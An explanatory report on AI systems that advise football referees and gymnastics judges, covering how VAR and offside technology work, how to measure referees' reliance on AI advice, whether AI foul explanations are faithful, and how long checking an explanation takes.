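# AI Explanations for Referees and Other Judges Under Time Pressure: Effects on Speed, Trust and Consistency

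## How officials decide and what an AI system can show them

Many sports officials, including referees, umpires and judges, now work with systems that track the ball, the players' limbs or a gymnast's body and use the measurements to propose or make a call. Some of these systems also give a reason, such as a line drawn across the pitch, a frozen frame of the contact, or a sentence about why a tackle deserves a card. Their designers hope the reasons will help officials follow good advice and catch bad advice. That can only happen if officials have time to look at the reasons, which depends on the kind of decision.

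### How much time an official has

Football referees make most of their calls almost at once. When a defender slides in from the side, misses the ball and catches a winger on the ankle, the referee sees it from one angle and at full speed, and blows the whistle or lets play go on. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, the board that writes football's laws, requires the referee to always decide first rather than leave the call to the cameras. IFAB reasons that officials who could answer "no decision" would become indecisive, and would have nothing to fall back on if the technology failed.

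The same tackle may then go to video review. The video assistant referee, or VAR, is a match official who watches the footage in a separate room and can advise the referee on goals, penalties, red cards and mistaken identity. IFAB sets no time limit for a review because it considers accuracy more important than speed, but it asks officials to work as efficiently as they can. A typical check takes well under a minute, and a referee's trip to the pitchside monitor takes about a minute. Refsplaining's *What training do video assistant referees receive?*, a first-hand account of the job, describes choosing among 15 to 50 cameras. The VAR must choose angles and replay speeds while the referee jogs to the screen.

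*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2021) measured the effect of this second look across 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. VARs checked 9,732 incidents, which led to 795 reviews, a little over one for every three matches. Accuracy rose from 92.1% for the referee's first decision to 98.3% after VAR intervention. Because the VARs were people with replay footage, the gain is evidence for a second look by a trained colleague, but it doesn't measure what a machine's advice, or a reason attached to that advice, would add.

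Judging panels have the most time. Gymnastics judges watch a whole routine before they post a score, which combines a D-score for difficulty with an E-score for execution, as the international gymnastics federation (FIG) defines them in its *Appendix to the Code of Points 2025-2028*. A panel can review a doubtful element before the score is final. Its work is also becoming more public. At a rhythmic gymnastics World Cup event in Sofia in March 2026, organisers displayed each judge's points in real time, according to FrancsJeux's *A system tested for greater transparency in grades* (2026).

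### Four places for an AI system

An AI system can advise an official before the call or after a first call, alert the official only when the call is probably wrong, or make the ruling itself when a player challenges.

Offside calls at the 2026 World Cup follow an advice-first workflow, in which officials get the system's advice before they decide. FIFA, football's world governing body, uses semi-automated offside technology that tracks the ball and the players' limbs. For this tournament, it arranged for clear offsides to be sent directly to the officials on the pitch (FIFA, *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities*, 2026). According to Complete Sports' *FIFA to use new VAR technology at 2026 World Cup* (2026), the assistant referee hears an audio alert if a player is more than 10 centimetres offside, but may keep the flag down if they suspect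 a malfunction. The assistant therefore has the final say on the flag. The alert includes no explanation, and the 3D replay that shows the offside is for the broadcast.

In a decision-first workflow, the official answers alone, then sees the system's answer and may change their own. Gymnastics introduced something close to this at its 2019 world championships. *Fujitsu video analysis at Worlds* (2019) reports that the superior jury, the judges who oversee a competition, could consult a Fujitsu tracking system when a gymnast's team queried a score or when a score was blocked. The panel had already judged the routine, and the superior jury made the final decision. In 2025 FIG announced that it would expand the system's use in support of the jury that sets difficulty scores.

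A system that alerts the referee only to a probable error would have the same role as the human VAR today. The VAR checks every potential goal, penalty and red card but normally stays silent unless the footage suggests what IFAB calls a clear and obvious error. The referee then decides whether to hold a review, and makes the final decision. The VAR's information is usually enough for factual matters such as a player's position, but the referee normally goes to the monitor for matters of judgment such as the force of a tackle.

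Why stay silent about a call that is probably, but not clearly, wrong? Mungan (2025), in *Optimal Real-Time Review Standards*, gives an economic answer. Let π be the VAR's estimate of the chance that the referee's call is right, and p the chance that the referee, once alerted, keeps the call anyway. An alert changes the outcome only if the referee gives way, which has probability 1 − p. A changed call corrects an error with probability 1 − π and creates a new one with probability π, a net gain of 1 − 2π. If a wrong call costs C and an interruption costs K, the VAR should speak up when

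(1 − p)(1 − 2π)C ≥ K.

If interruptions did no harm, the VAR should alert the referee whenever the call is more likely wrong than right. If K, the harm from an interruption, is positive, the VAR needs stronger evidence that the call is wrong. Suppose an interruption is three tenths as bad as a wrong call. If the referee always gives way, an alert is worthwhile only when π, the probability that the original call is right, is 0.35 or lower. If the referee keeps the original call half the time, π has to be 0.2 or lower.

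IFAB's standard for intervening requires more than even odds that the call was wrong, so on Mungan's model it makes sense only if stopping the game does some harm. Football therefore puts accuracy above speed during a review but lets speed count in the decision to start one. Refsplaining describes an early working rule that a call stood if 20 per cent of the VARs thought it correct, and reports that the threshold for intervening has since risen slightly because people in the game wanted fewer interruptions. The Premier League (2026) tells its officials to keep a high threshold in the 2026/27 season. According to beIN SPORTS's *UEFA Tightens VAR Guidelines to Reduce Match Interruptions*, UEFA, which governs European football, has gone further and treats a long check as a sign that the original decision was not clearly wrong.

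Under a challenge system, the official no longer has the final say. *From prediction to execution* cites a figure from professional tennis in 2006 and 2007. Players disputed 1,473 line calls in that period, and the cameras proved them right 39.3% of the time. This rate doesn't measure how often line judges err, because players chose to challenge calls they doubted. Baseball now has a similar system for pitches, the subject of *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026). No one weighs the system's explanation before the ruling, so it can affect only whether players, crowd and umpire accept the result, and perhaps how the umpire calls the next pitch.

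### What a system can show about one tackle

In the example of the winger's ankle, a recommendation is just the call that the system proposes, such as "foul, yellow card". *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that recommends a type of foul and a sanction.

A confidence figure is a number attached to the recommendation, say 80%. If the system is well calibrated, about 80 in every 100 recommendations with that figure are right. A low figure can prompt a referee to be careful, but it doesn't show where on the screen to look.

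An explanation is anything shown in support of the call. For this tackle it might be the camera view that shows the contact most clearly, a marker on the ankle, or a sentence such as "The defender arrived after the ball had gone and struck the ankle with the sole of the boot." *X-VARS* (2024) describes a system that writes reasons of this sort. A referee can compare such a reason with the footage, but can't do that with "80%". Officials in the video room at the 2022 World Cup made this kind of check for offside. Before telling the referee, they checked the moment of the pass that the offside system had selected and the line it had drawn, which took a few seconds, according to FIFA.

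A reason can also be wrong when the call is right. For example, a yellow card may be correct even if the explanation puts the contact on the ankle when it was on the shin. Accurate footage can mislead too. Schneider and Zhou (2026), in Western News, cite a study in which 88 elite referees from five countries gave more severe sanctions after watching slow-motion footage than after watching footage at normal speed. IFAB accordingly says that officials should generally use slow motion only for facts such as the point of contact, and should judge the intensity of a challenge at normal speed.

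### Counting reliance on ten clips

Decision latency is the time from the start of an incident, or of a video clip in an experiment, to the official's final call. If a referee whistles two seconds after a tackle starts and confirms a yellow card at the monitor 70 seconds later, the latency is 72 seconds, and the review takes up only part of that time.

Two rates describe how well an official uses advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the official accepts. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that the official rejects, and so decides wrongly. Suppose three referees each judge whether the same ten clips show a foul, with the system's recommendation on screen. The recommendation is right on six clips and wrong on four.

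| | Referee A | Referee B | Referee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 6) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 4) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Under-reliance | 1/6 = 17% | 3/6 = 50% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Correct final calls (of 10) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three referees are 60% accurate, but C accepts everything and B rejects half of the good advice, so a trainer would have to tell them opposite things. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines two kinds of error, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. Counting how often a referee follows the system doesn't show how well they choose, either. Someone who accepts six recommendations may have picked the six right ones, or three right and three wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this distinction formally, defining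 reliance as the probability of following the recommendation and separately measuring the loss from failing to tell good cases from bad ones.

The two rates don't show whether Referee A, who accepted three wrong recommendations, would have made the same mistakes unaided. Only a decision-first experiment, which records an answer before the advice appears, can show that. Suppose A's first answers had already matched the system on two of the four wrong recommendations and four of the six right ones. The advice then changed two calls, one for the better and one for the worse, and left A's accuracy at 60%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance and gives formulas that divide by the number of cases in which the person and the system disagreed at first. A disagreed with the system at first in four cases and changed a right call to a wrong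 one in one of them, so A's over-reliance is 25% by this method instead of 75%. Published rates can therefore be compared only if they use the same denominator.

Trust is how much a person says they believe in a system, usually as a rating on a questionnaire. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis give reasons why the two may not match. People may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right. They may also distrust a system and still have to rely on it. An assistant referee who hears the offside alert as an attacker runs towards goal may privately doubt it and raise the flag anyway. That assistant's trust score would not show how many wrong alerts led to a flag.

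### Who took part in the experiments

Very little of the evidence on explanations comes from referees. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers. They judged hotel reviews, loan applications, bird species and maze routes, and none of the tasks was officiating. Most participants had no special training in the task and little to lose from a mistake, and about a third of the studies used a simulated AI system.

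In sport, *Enhancing Football Refereeing with AI* reports an experiment with four groups of 20 referees, who each judged 25 foul clips. The groups differed in whether and when they saw the VARS recommendation. The paper's published summary mentions no test of explanations. In *Time added on*, Low, Cox and colleagues (2026) had people make foul decisions on Premier League clips, but they varied the number of AI teammates, not the reasons the teammates gave. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Football Refereeing*, Protschky, Feulner and Guggenberger (2025) interviewed referees from Germany's Bundesliga because research on AI-supported refereeing was so limited. Interviews can reveal what referees want from a system, but they cannot measure how a written reason changes a call. The nearest evidence on that comes from experiments with other trained people, above all in medicine. Match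 records from baseball and tennis cover real officials with something at stake, but nobody varied the reasons those officials saw.

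## The AI systems that explain refereeing decisions

Engineers have built explanations for officials in four main forms: a weight for each camera view, a written reason, a citation of a rule or past case, and a drawing of measured positions. Research groups developed the first three for football fouls, and the fourth is already in use for offside and gymnastics.

An official needs to know whether an explanation fits the footage and whether it is faithful, researchers' term for an explanation that reflects what led the system to its call. An explanation can fit the footage and persuade a referee without being faithful.

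### Weights on camera views

The 2024 version of VARS, by Held and colleagues, takes a live clip of an incident and one or more replay clips. Each clip covers about a second in 16 frames, roughly half from before the contact and half from after it. A neural network, the encoder, converts each clip into a list of numbers called a feature vector. VARS merges these vectors into one, and two classifiers then use it to choose a type of foul (eight options, such as holding or elbowing) and a severity (no offence, or an offence with no card, a yellow card or a red card).

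An earlier version merged the vectors by taking the average or the maximum of each number, whatever the clips showed. The 2024 version gives each view a weight, in four steps:

1. Multiply each feature vector by a matrix of numbers learned in training, then take the dot product of every pair of results, including each one with itself. The dot product is high when two vectors are long and point the same way, so it serves as a similarity score.
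2. Replace negative scores with zero, and divide every score by the total of all the scores.
3. Add up each view's row of scores. The sum is that view's weight.
4. Multiply each feature vector by its weight and add the results together. The classifiers work from this single vector.

Suppose the tackle on the winger's ankle has a live clip and two replays, with these similarity scores:

| | Live clip | Replay 1 | Replay 2 | Row sum | Weight |
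|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live clip | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Replay 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Replay 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.40 |

The nine scores add up to 20, so the live clip's weight is 4/20 and each replay's is 8/20. An official would see 20%, 40% and 40% beside the three clips.

Held and colleagues suggest that these weights could speed up a review by pointing the VAR to the most informative camera. In the two incidents they show, each with three views, the live clip has the lowest weight and is filmed from far away. Compared with taking the maximum, the weights also raised accuracy from 45% to 50% on the type of foul and from 43% to 46% on severity, while adding only 0.1% to the size of the model.

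The weights are useful to the classifiers, but they don't necessarily show which view decided the call, because a view scores high for resembling the other views. Two replays from neighbouring cameras would raise each other's weights even if a defender's leg hid the ankle in both. If only a camera behind the goal showed the studs, its view might get a low weight. Training can reduce this problem because the learned matrix can make the comparison depend on features that matter for fouls.

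A view's score with itself also distorts the weights. If the live clip's score with itself were 8 instead of 2, its weight would rise from 0.20 to 0.38, the highest of the three, even though the clip would be no more similar to the replays.

A simplified classifier shows how far the weights can mislead. Say it gives a yellow card when its score is above zero, and that the live clip alone would score +3 and each replay −0.5. With the weights from the table, the score is

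0.2 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2,

so the system recommends a yellow card. If an engineer removes the first replay, the weights of the two remaining clips become 0.375 and 0.625, the score rises to 0.81 and the card stays. If the engineer removes the live clip instead, the score falls to −0.5 and the card disappears. The clip with the lowest weight decided the call, and an official who followed the weights would have spent the review watching the other two. The real classifiers have two layers and do not simply add up a score from each view, so it is even harder to read the effect of one view from its weight.

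### Written reasons

The system in *X-VARS* writes a reason for the call, whereas a weight can only show an official where to look. It uses a single camera view. Much as in VARS, an encoder processes 16 frames, and two classifiers predict the type of foul and its severity. A language model then answers a question such as "What card would you give? Why?", using the two predicted labels as words and the video features in a form that it can process alongside the words.

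The researchers trained the encoder and classifiers on labelled fouls, froze them, and then trained part of the language model on referees' answers. More than 70 referees, with an average of 655 matches each, watched clips and answered whether the incident was a foul and why, what card it deserved and why, whether the defender stopped a promising attack or a chance to score, and whether the referee could have played advantage. This produced about 22,000 question-answer pairs from 10,000 clips, and the answers averaged nearly 25 words. Some incidents have answers from more than one referee, and these can conflict. One referee gave no card for a tackle because its intensity was low, while another called the same tackle reckless and gave a yellow. The model therefore learned from several defensible ways of justifying a call.

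In this second stage of training, the researchers gave the language model the correct labels because they worried that the classifiers' predictions would be too unreliable. In use, the model receives the predictions, which are often wrong. Training on correct labels could teach the model to justify whatever label it gets. To test for that, the researchers compared the severity in the model's written answers with the severity the classifier had predicted. The two matched in 76% of cases, so the model was not just copying the label.

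The written answers were also more accurate, giving the correct severity in 62% of clips, against 52% for the classifier. If all three figures come from the same clips, the text was right and the classifier wrong in 10 to 17 of every 100 clips, and the reverse was true in at most 7. The disagreement would be a problem on a review screen that showed the classifier's label as the recommendation and the text as the explanation, because about one explanation in four would support a different severity.

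Twenty football referees rated explanations without knowing whether a referee or the model had written them. Each referee judged 20 random five-second clips, with no time limit, and scored from 1 to 5 how well the explanation fitted the video and the Laws of the Game. Human explanations averaged 4.0 and the model's 3.8. The raters disagreed or strongly disagreed with 20% of the model's explanations and 13% of the human ones. Most of the clips on which they disagreed with the model showed types of foul that are rare in the training data, such as a push or an elbow to the face.

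The model can write reasons that referees accept when they have time to think about them. The study didn't test whether these reasons help a referee make a call, because the raters judged explanations instead of making calls with and without them. The raters also couldn't judge whether the explanations reflected how the model reached its decisions, since they saw only the clip and the text.

The model sometimes describes actions that are not in the clip. In one clip, a defender held an opponent, and the referee's reference answer was no card. A version of the model that ran without the classifiers' labels also answered no card, but its explanation wrongly described the defender pushing the attacker in the back. The version with labels correctly described the holding.

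Newer models also report events that didn't happen. *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose video models on 925 clips from 11 sports, with questions written by about 30 certified referees. The best model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, answered 61% of the questions correctly. When models had to choose the reason for a foul or penalty from four options, the best score was 53%. On clips of normal play with no violation, Gemini 3 Flash reported a foul 38% of the time. Gemini's reasons sometimes included invented events, such as a referee signalling a penalty after a legal body check. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

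### Citing the Laws and past cases

A system that looks up its reasons should have less room to invent them. Meng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerRef-Agents*, divided the work among five agents, each of them a model with its own instructions:

- The video agent describes the players' actions, the point of contact and the intensity in words, and suggests one of four sanctions.
- The context agent receives details of the match, such as the competition and the teams, and recommends lenient, normal or strict refereeing.
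- The rule agent receives the pages of the 2025/26 Laws of the Game that most resemble the video agent's description, and picks out the clause that applies.
- The case agent does the same with a database of 184 past incidents, most of them from World Cups and the top European leagues.
- The chief referee agent reads all four reports, chooses the sanction and writes the explanation.

An official would see a sanction, the Law that supports it and, if there is one, a past case that also supports it. The system also logs what each agent wrote, so the official could in principle trace the call back to those outputs.

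The weak point is the video agent's description, because the rule and case agents search with it instead of the footage. If the video agent describes a trip as a fair tackle, the rule agent will look up what the Laws say about fair tackles, and the system will cite a real rule that doesn't apply to the incident.

Meng and colleagues tested the system on 1,218 questions from referee exams and on 600 foul clips. It answered 79.6% of the exam questions correctly but chose the right sanction for only 40.2% of the clips, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, scored 77.8% and 37.7% without any lookup. The system does well on the exam questions, which state the facts in words so that it only has to apply a rule, but on the clips it has to establish the facts itself.

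Removing the rule agent raised accuracy on the clips to 42.5%, a gain of 14 clips out of 600. The researchers suggest that strict rule-following may be too rigid for subjective incidents, and that past cases are a better guide. The difference is small, but it gives no sign that citing the Laws improved the calls.

Three referees certified by the Chinese Football Association then rated explanations from the system and from GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. The explanations covered 100 exam questions and 50 clips. The system averaged 3.65 overall, and GPT-4o averaged 3.36. On the clips alone, the averages were 3.06 and 2.73. One referee rated the two almost equally on the clips, with averages of 2.76 for the system and 2.70 for GPT-4o.

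The scores on the clips are hard to square with the accuracy figures. The rating scale reserves 3 and above for explanations with a correct conclusion. If 60% of the system's sanctions are wrong and those explanations earn at most 2, the average cannot exceed

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2,

even if every other explanation is perfect. An average of 3.06 is very close to that limit. Either the 50 clips were easier than the rest, or the referees accepted some sanctions that the benchmark counts as wrong. The second possibility is quite likely, because referees often disagree about severity. The comparison also can't show what the citations contributed, since GPT-4o differed from the system in several other ways. A fairer test would have included the version without the rule agent.

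In *SoccerNet-FoulRet*, Jacobus, Sait and colleagues (2026) propose a tool that would show the referee similar past fouls and the decisions made on them, but leave the reasoning to the referee instead of recommending a decision. Software can't yet find good precedents reliably. For 693 fouls, each with about four approved precedents in a collection of 2,916 clips, the researchers counted how often a method ranked at least one of those precedents in its top ten. The best model did so for 4.62% of the fouls and a combination of VARS and X-VARS for 3.17%, compared with 1.35% expected by chance.

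The combination fails partly because it discards every clip whose predicted type of foul differs from that of the foul under review. In one case VARS classified an elbowing offence as a "challenge", which removed the elbowing precedents before the system compared any written reasons. The success rates are probably too low, because the researchers checked only about five clips for each foul and gave no credit for other good precedents. They also did the checking themselves, and working referees might choose different precedents.

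### How often the foul systems are right

The 2024 scores for VARS and X-VARS come from SoccerNet-MVFoul, a collection of 3,901 incidents in which some answers are far more common than others. The VARS training set, for example, contains only 27 red-card fouls, so a system can score well on plain accuracy by favouring the common sanctions. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for each possible answer. On this measure, a system that always gave the same answer would score 25% on severity, which has four options, and 12.5% on the type of foul, which has eight. VARS reached 34% on severity and 41% on the type of foul. X-VARS reached only 35% on severity, although its plain accuracy was 62%.

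Results improved in 2025. *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (Giancola, Cioppa and colleagues, 2025) ranks 24 teams on a separate set of fouls from the same collection. The winner scored 48.4% on type and 56.1% on severity, for a combined balanced accuracy of 52.2%, compared with 44.8% for the previous year's winner and 37.0% for the organisers' baseline system.

The ranking rewards systems that recognise rare sanctions, which may not be what a referee wants. The winner's plain accuracy on severity was 38.9%, below the baseline's 47.5%. A referee whose incidents had the same mix as the test set would have seen more wrong recommendations from the winner than from the baseline. The winning model also merges its camera views by taking the maximum, so it has no view weights to show a referee.

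For 2026 the organisers dropped the separate foul contest and made fouls one of 14 kinds of question in a multiple-choice test. According to Cioppa, Giancola and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results*, the best team answered 98% of the 500 questions correctly, or all but ten. If the 14 kinds were equally common, about 36 questions would be on fouls, and even if all ten errors were among them, the system would have got over 70% of the foul questions right. The organisers don't report how many questions there were of each kind. Several teams also used match records and player databases, which help to identify a player but not to judge a tackle. The 2024 scores probably understate what current systems can do, but the 2026 results don't include a foul score to replace them.

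### Drawings of measured positions

Whether a player is offside is a factual question, so a system can measure it and draw the measurement. According to FIFA, 12 cameras under the stadium roof at the 2022 World Cup located up to 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second, while a sensor inside the ball sent data 500 times a second. The software used the ball data to find the moment of the pass, then compared the attacker's foremost point at that moment with the second-last defender's, ignoring hands and arms, which do not count for offside. After the video officials checked the result, the software turned the same position data into a 3D animation for the stadium screens and broadcasters.

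*X-VARS* cites the offside animation as an example of transparency, because referees and spectators can check the positions by eye. The animation is also more faithful than a written reason from a language model, since it draws the same positions that decided the call. However, it doesn't show the uncertainty. Suppose an attacker runs towards goal at 7 metres per second while the defender steps up at 3 metres per second. The gap between them changes by 10 metres per second, or 20 centimetres between camera frames. The ball sensor narrows the timing to about 2 centimetres of movement, but the software still has to estimate where the players were between frames.

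The tracked points also don't form a complete body, so a toe or shoulder in the animation partly reflects the software's model of a human figure. Its edge looks equally sharp whether the measurement is off by 1 centimetre or 5, so viewers who see a toe over the line can't tell how uncertain the measurement is. The 10-centimetre threshold for automatic alerts at the 2026 World Cup leaves some room for errors of this size.

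Gymnastics systems measure joint angles in a similar way. The Fujitsu system that the superior jury could consult in 2019 used laser sensors to capture the gymnast's shape in three dimensions. Software fitted a skeleton to that shape and compared the movement with a library of known elements. A judge could view the figure from different sides, with the angles marked. To find the angle at the shoulder, for example, software can take a line a from the shoulder to the elbow and a line b from the shoulder to the hip, and use

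cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Such a number matters because deductions depend on angles. In men's gymnastics, a static hold up to 15 degrees from the correct position is a small error, with a deduction of 0.1 points. From 16 to 30 degrees, it is a medium error, with a deduction of 0.3. In a cross on the rings, a gymnast should hold both arms horizontal. If the software places the hand 2 centimetres too low on an arm 60 centimetres long, the measured angle is wrong by about 2 degrees. A true 14 degrees could then appear as 16, and a judge who relied on the display would deduct 0.3 points instead of 0.1.

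Whether the display explains a call depends on whether software or judges made it. If software set the deduction from the angle, the angle would be a faithful explanation of the deduction. In 2019 the superior jury received the angle only after the panel had scored the routine by eye, so the angle was new evidence and could not explain the panel's score.

### Testing whether a reason is faithful

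To test faithfulness, a researcher changes what the explanation names and checks whether the call changes too. The offside drawing passes, because moving the attacker's measured foot back behind the line changes the call. For VARS, the researcher can remove the camera view with the highest weight, as in the example with the live clip. For X-VARS, the researcher can leave the footage alone and replace the classifier's "yellow card" in the prompt with "no offence". If the written reason changes to match, it depended on the label, even if it mentions only the ankle.

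The test of the rule agent in SoccerRef-Agents was of this kind, but it measured overall accuracy. Accuracy changed when the researchers removed the agent, so the Laws it retrieved must have affected some calls. A referee can't tell from that result whether the Law cited for a particular tackle affected that call.

*SoccerLens* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether models rely on the parts of a video that show the event, also suggests that football models often reach right answers from the wrong evidence. Of the three football models it covers, the most accurate was weaker at relying on the right parts of the picture, and none scored above 50% on any measure of this kind.

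Xu and colleagues found that the wording of the question influenced the calls, which a written reason could easily leave out. When the researchers phrased the question to suggest an offence, Gemini 3 Flash chose a penalty for 77% of normal clips, up from 58%. X-VARS was steadier and mostly kept to its call when its developers asked leading questions, such as whether a defender should get a red card.

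Adding the soundtrack raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score from 61% to 77%. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since the sound of a contact is evidence about it. But broadcast sound also includes the commentary, and Xu and colleagues warn that models can use commentators' descriptions and referees' gestures as shortcuts.

A true statement about where the studs landed helps a referee judge the tackle, however the system arrived at it, if the referee can check the statement and knows what follows from it. The statement is less useful when the referee also treats the system's call as a second opinion. Suppose the referee wrongly whistles for a foul, and the whistle on the soundtrack leads the system to recommend a foul too. The system then writes a sentence about contact with the ankle, and there was some contact. The referee checks the replay, finds that the sentence is true, and takes the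 recommendation as independent support for the mistaken call.

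## How much time an explanation takes

Checking a reason against the footage takes time. When a system offers both a recommendation and an explanation, the time taken to decide has up to five parts: finding the evidence, forming a view, reading the explanation, comparing it with that view, and committing to a call. An explanation could change how long each part takes, for example when a VAR reviews a late tackle on a winger's ankle.

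| Part | What the VAR does | Effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | Looks for the angle and frame that show the contact | Shorter, if it points to the right angle |
| Forming a view | Judges where the boot landed and how hard | Shorter for facts such as position, little change for force |
| Reading | Takes in the reason | Added |
| Comparing | Checks the reason against the footage | Added, and longer if the two clash |
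| Committing | Advises the referee or stays silent | Shorter if it settles a doubt, longer if it raises one |

Reading and comparing together make up the verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to check from the explanation whether the recommendation is right. An explanation speeds up a review only if it saves more time elsewhere than this checking takes.

Officials can also skip parts of the decision. An assistant referee who raises the flag as soon as an alert sounds is using the advice in the quickest way, but has formed no view of their own and so cannot catch a wrong alert. A shorter response time can therefore mean that an explanation helped someone see the evidence sooner or that the person stopped looking at it.

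Football's review procedures don't yet set aside time for an AI explanation. UEFA sets out four steps for a referee at the pitchside monitor: identify the offence, assess the technical facts, watch the context at normal speed and decide. A referee who also had to read an explanation would need to do so between those steps.

### Reading a 25-word reason

The referees who supplied the training answers for X-VARS wrote nearly 25 words on average. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, or four words a second, a reason of that length takes

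25 ÷ 4 = 6.25 seconds.

That is too long for a call on the pitch. A referee who whistles two seconds after a tackle could read eight words in that time, but would have to look away from the players to do it. Even the 18-word example explanation given earlier, about the sole of the boot, would take four and a half seconds.

The alert at the 2026 World Cup is much shorter. According to CGTN (2026), the assistant referee hears "offside, offside, offside" in an earpiece, or "delay" if the margin is too narrow for the system to call. The assistant can keep watching the play while listening, but the alert is short because it includes no explanation.

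A video review leaves more time for an explanation. The Sunday Post (2024) reports an average of 46 seconds for decisions that used semi-automated offside technology at Euro 2024, and a 25-word reason would take up about a seventh of that. Written reasons are more likely to be used in foul reviews, which can take longer, especially if the referee goes to the monitor.

Whether the six seconds are worth spending depends on what the reason contains. Suppose a VAR would normally watch five angles of the tackle for five seconds each, 25 seconds in all. The system's reason names the camera that shows the contact best. The VAR reads the reason in about 6 seconds, watches that angle and one other as a check, and finishes after 16 seconds, 9 seconds sooner. If the reason names a useless camera, the VAR watches those two angles and then the other three, and finishes after 31 seconds, 6 seconds later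 than without help. If a share q of the reasons are bad, the average saving is

9(1 − q) − 6q = 9 − 15q seconds.

If the VAR notices the bad reasons, the system saves time as long as fewer than 60% of its reasons are bad. A VAR who misses a bad reason also finishes in 16 seconds, but possibly with the wrong call. A reason that names no camera or frame, such as "the challenge was reckless", adds six seconds of reading and doesn't shorten the search.

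### How long reviews last in football

When FIFA first tried video reviews in football in 2016, they were meant to take no more than six seconds, according to The Republic's *Premier League's slow slide into video review chaos*. An explanation that took six seconds would have used all of that time. By late 2023, a review could last close to six minutes.

IFAB's protocol sets no time limit for reviews, and FIFA has declined to impose one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes FIFA's refereeing chief, Pierluigi Collina, as saying that a longer review doesn't mean the referee is lazy or slow. UEFA has set a tight limit for wrongly awarded corners. In the 2026/27 season, officials in its competitions may change one to a goal kick only if they can complete the review immediately and without delaying the restart (UEFA, 2026). Reading a written explanation would probably use up the time available.

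Most published times are for semi-automated offside technology, and several are forecasts. Before the 2022 World Cup, FIFA estimated that the technology would cut the average offside decision from 70 seconds to between 20 and 25 seconds, according to The Independent's *Semi-automated offside technology to be used at World Cup in Qatar*.

UEFA's measured averages are about twice as long as that forecast. The average was 46 seconds at Euro 2024 and, according to The Sunday Post, 58 seconds in the 2023/24 Champions League, which used the same kind of technology. Checks of all kinds averaged 51 seconds at Euro 2024 and 56 in the Champions League. When UEFA included reviews at the pitchside monitor, the Euro 2024 average was 96 seconds. UEFA's *Positive start for EURO 2024 referees* (2024) reports 20 interventions in the group stage, and the referee went to the monitor in eight of them.

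Poole's *On the right lines* reports that VAR teams using the technology in the first two rounds of the 2022/23 Champions League reached decisions 52 seconds faster on average than teams in the Europa League, which didn't have it. The saving is close to what FIFA forecast, but two rounds are a small sample and the competitions had different matches. The figure is also hard to fit with later figures. If offside decisions took 58 seconds with the technology and 52 seconds more without it, the older method would have taken 110 seconds, well above FIFA's average of 70. UEFA and FIFA probably started and stopped timing at different points.

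The Premier League publishes a different measure, the average delay per match, which fell from 64 seconds in 2023/24 to 36 seconds after 11 rounds of 2024/25. BBC's *Semi-automated offsides start in Premier League* reports an average of 39 seconds by the time the league introduced semi-automated offside on 12 April 2025, so most of the improvement on the previous season did not come from automated measurement. The Premier League forecast that the technology would cut the average offside check by a further 31 seconds, but a saving per check can't be subtracted from a delay per match.

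In its June announcement, FIFA promised faster offside decisions at the 2026 World Cup but gave no durations. BBC's *Is VAR being used differently at the World Cup* (2026) reports that the audio alert largely ended delayed flags, where the assistant waits for an attack to finish before signalling. The alert also removed the need for a VAR review of some disallowed goals. But one offside decision in Spain's match against Saudi Arabia took three minutes because the system confused two players.

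Automation does little to speed up decisions that depend on judgment. The review that gave Argentina a penalty against Austria at the same tournament lasted three minutes and 40 seconds. In a Premier League match between Chelsea and Tottenham in 2025, officials took about four minutes to disallow one goal for offside and more than three to disallow another for a foul. The BBC reported confidence that semi-automated offside would have cut about two minutes from the first delay, but it would have saved no time on the second. Foul reviews are also the ones a written reason would have to help with, because no measurement can settle them.

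### Measuring a position and showing it

Semi-automated offside technology both measures the players' positions and shows them, and the published durations don't separate the effects of the two. Video officials used to place the offside lines themselves, but now they only check the lines the software places. Automating the measurement saves the time spent placing lines, and would do so even if the software announced only "offside".

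According to heise online's *EURO 2024*, the system delivers its images within five seconds. A person must still look at them, because the technology can locate players but can't interpret everything the offside law covers, so FIFA expected the whole process to take 15 to 25 seconds. If the images also arrived within five seconds at Euro 2024, then people spent about 41 of the 46 seconds on work such as checking the lines and the players' involvement and talking to the referee, which is the only part a better explanation could shorten.

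The 3D animation for spectators can't shorten the decision, because it comes afterwards and, as Collina told FIFA (2022), is "not related to the decision-making process". Poole suggests that the 3D image also speeds up the process, but supports this with a remark by UEFA's head of refereeing, Roberto Rosetti, that finding the correct line from a two-dimensional picture is very complex. Rosetti's remark is an argument for automating the measurement. At Euro 2024 the stadium screens showed VAR explanations for one minute, according to Inside World Football's *Rosetti says VAR is now quicker and yellow cards are coming faster* (2024). That was longer than the average offside decision took, but the explanations were for spectators to read, not referees.

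Video officials see the offside lines before they decide, so the lines could affect how long a decision takes. To measure this effect, a league could give half of its VAR teams the lines and the other half only the word "offside" from the same software, then compare the times. The published averages can't isolate the effect because they come from competitions that changed the measurement and the display together.

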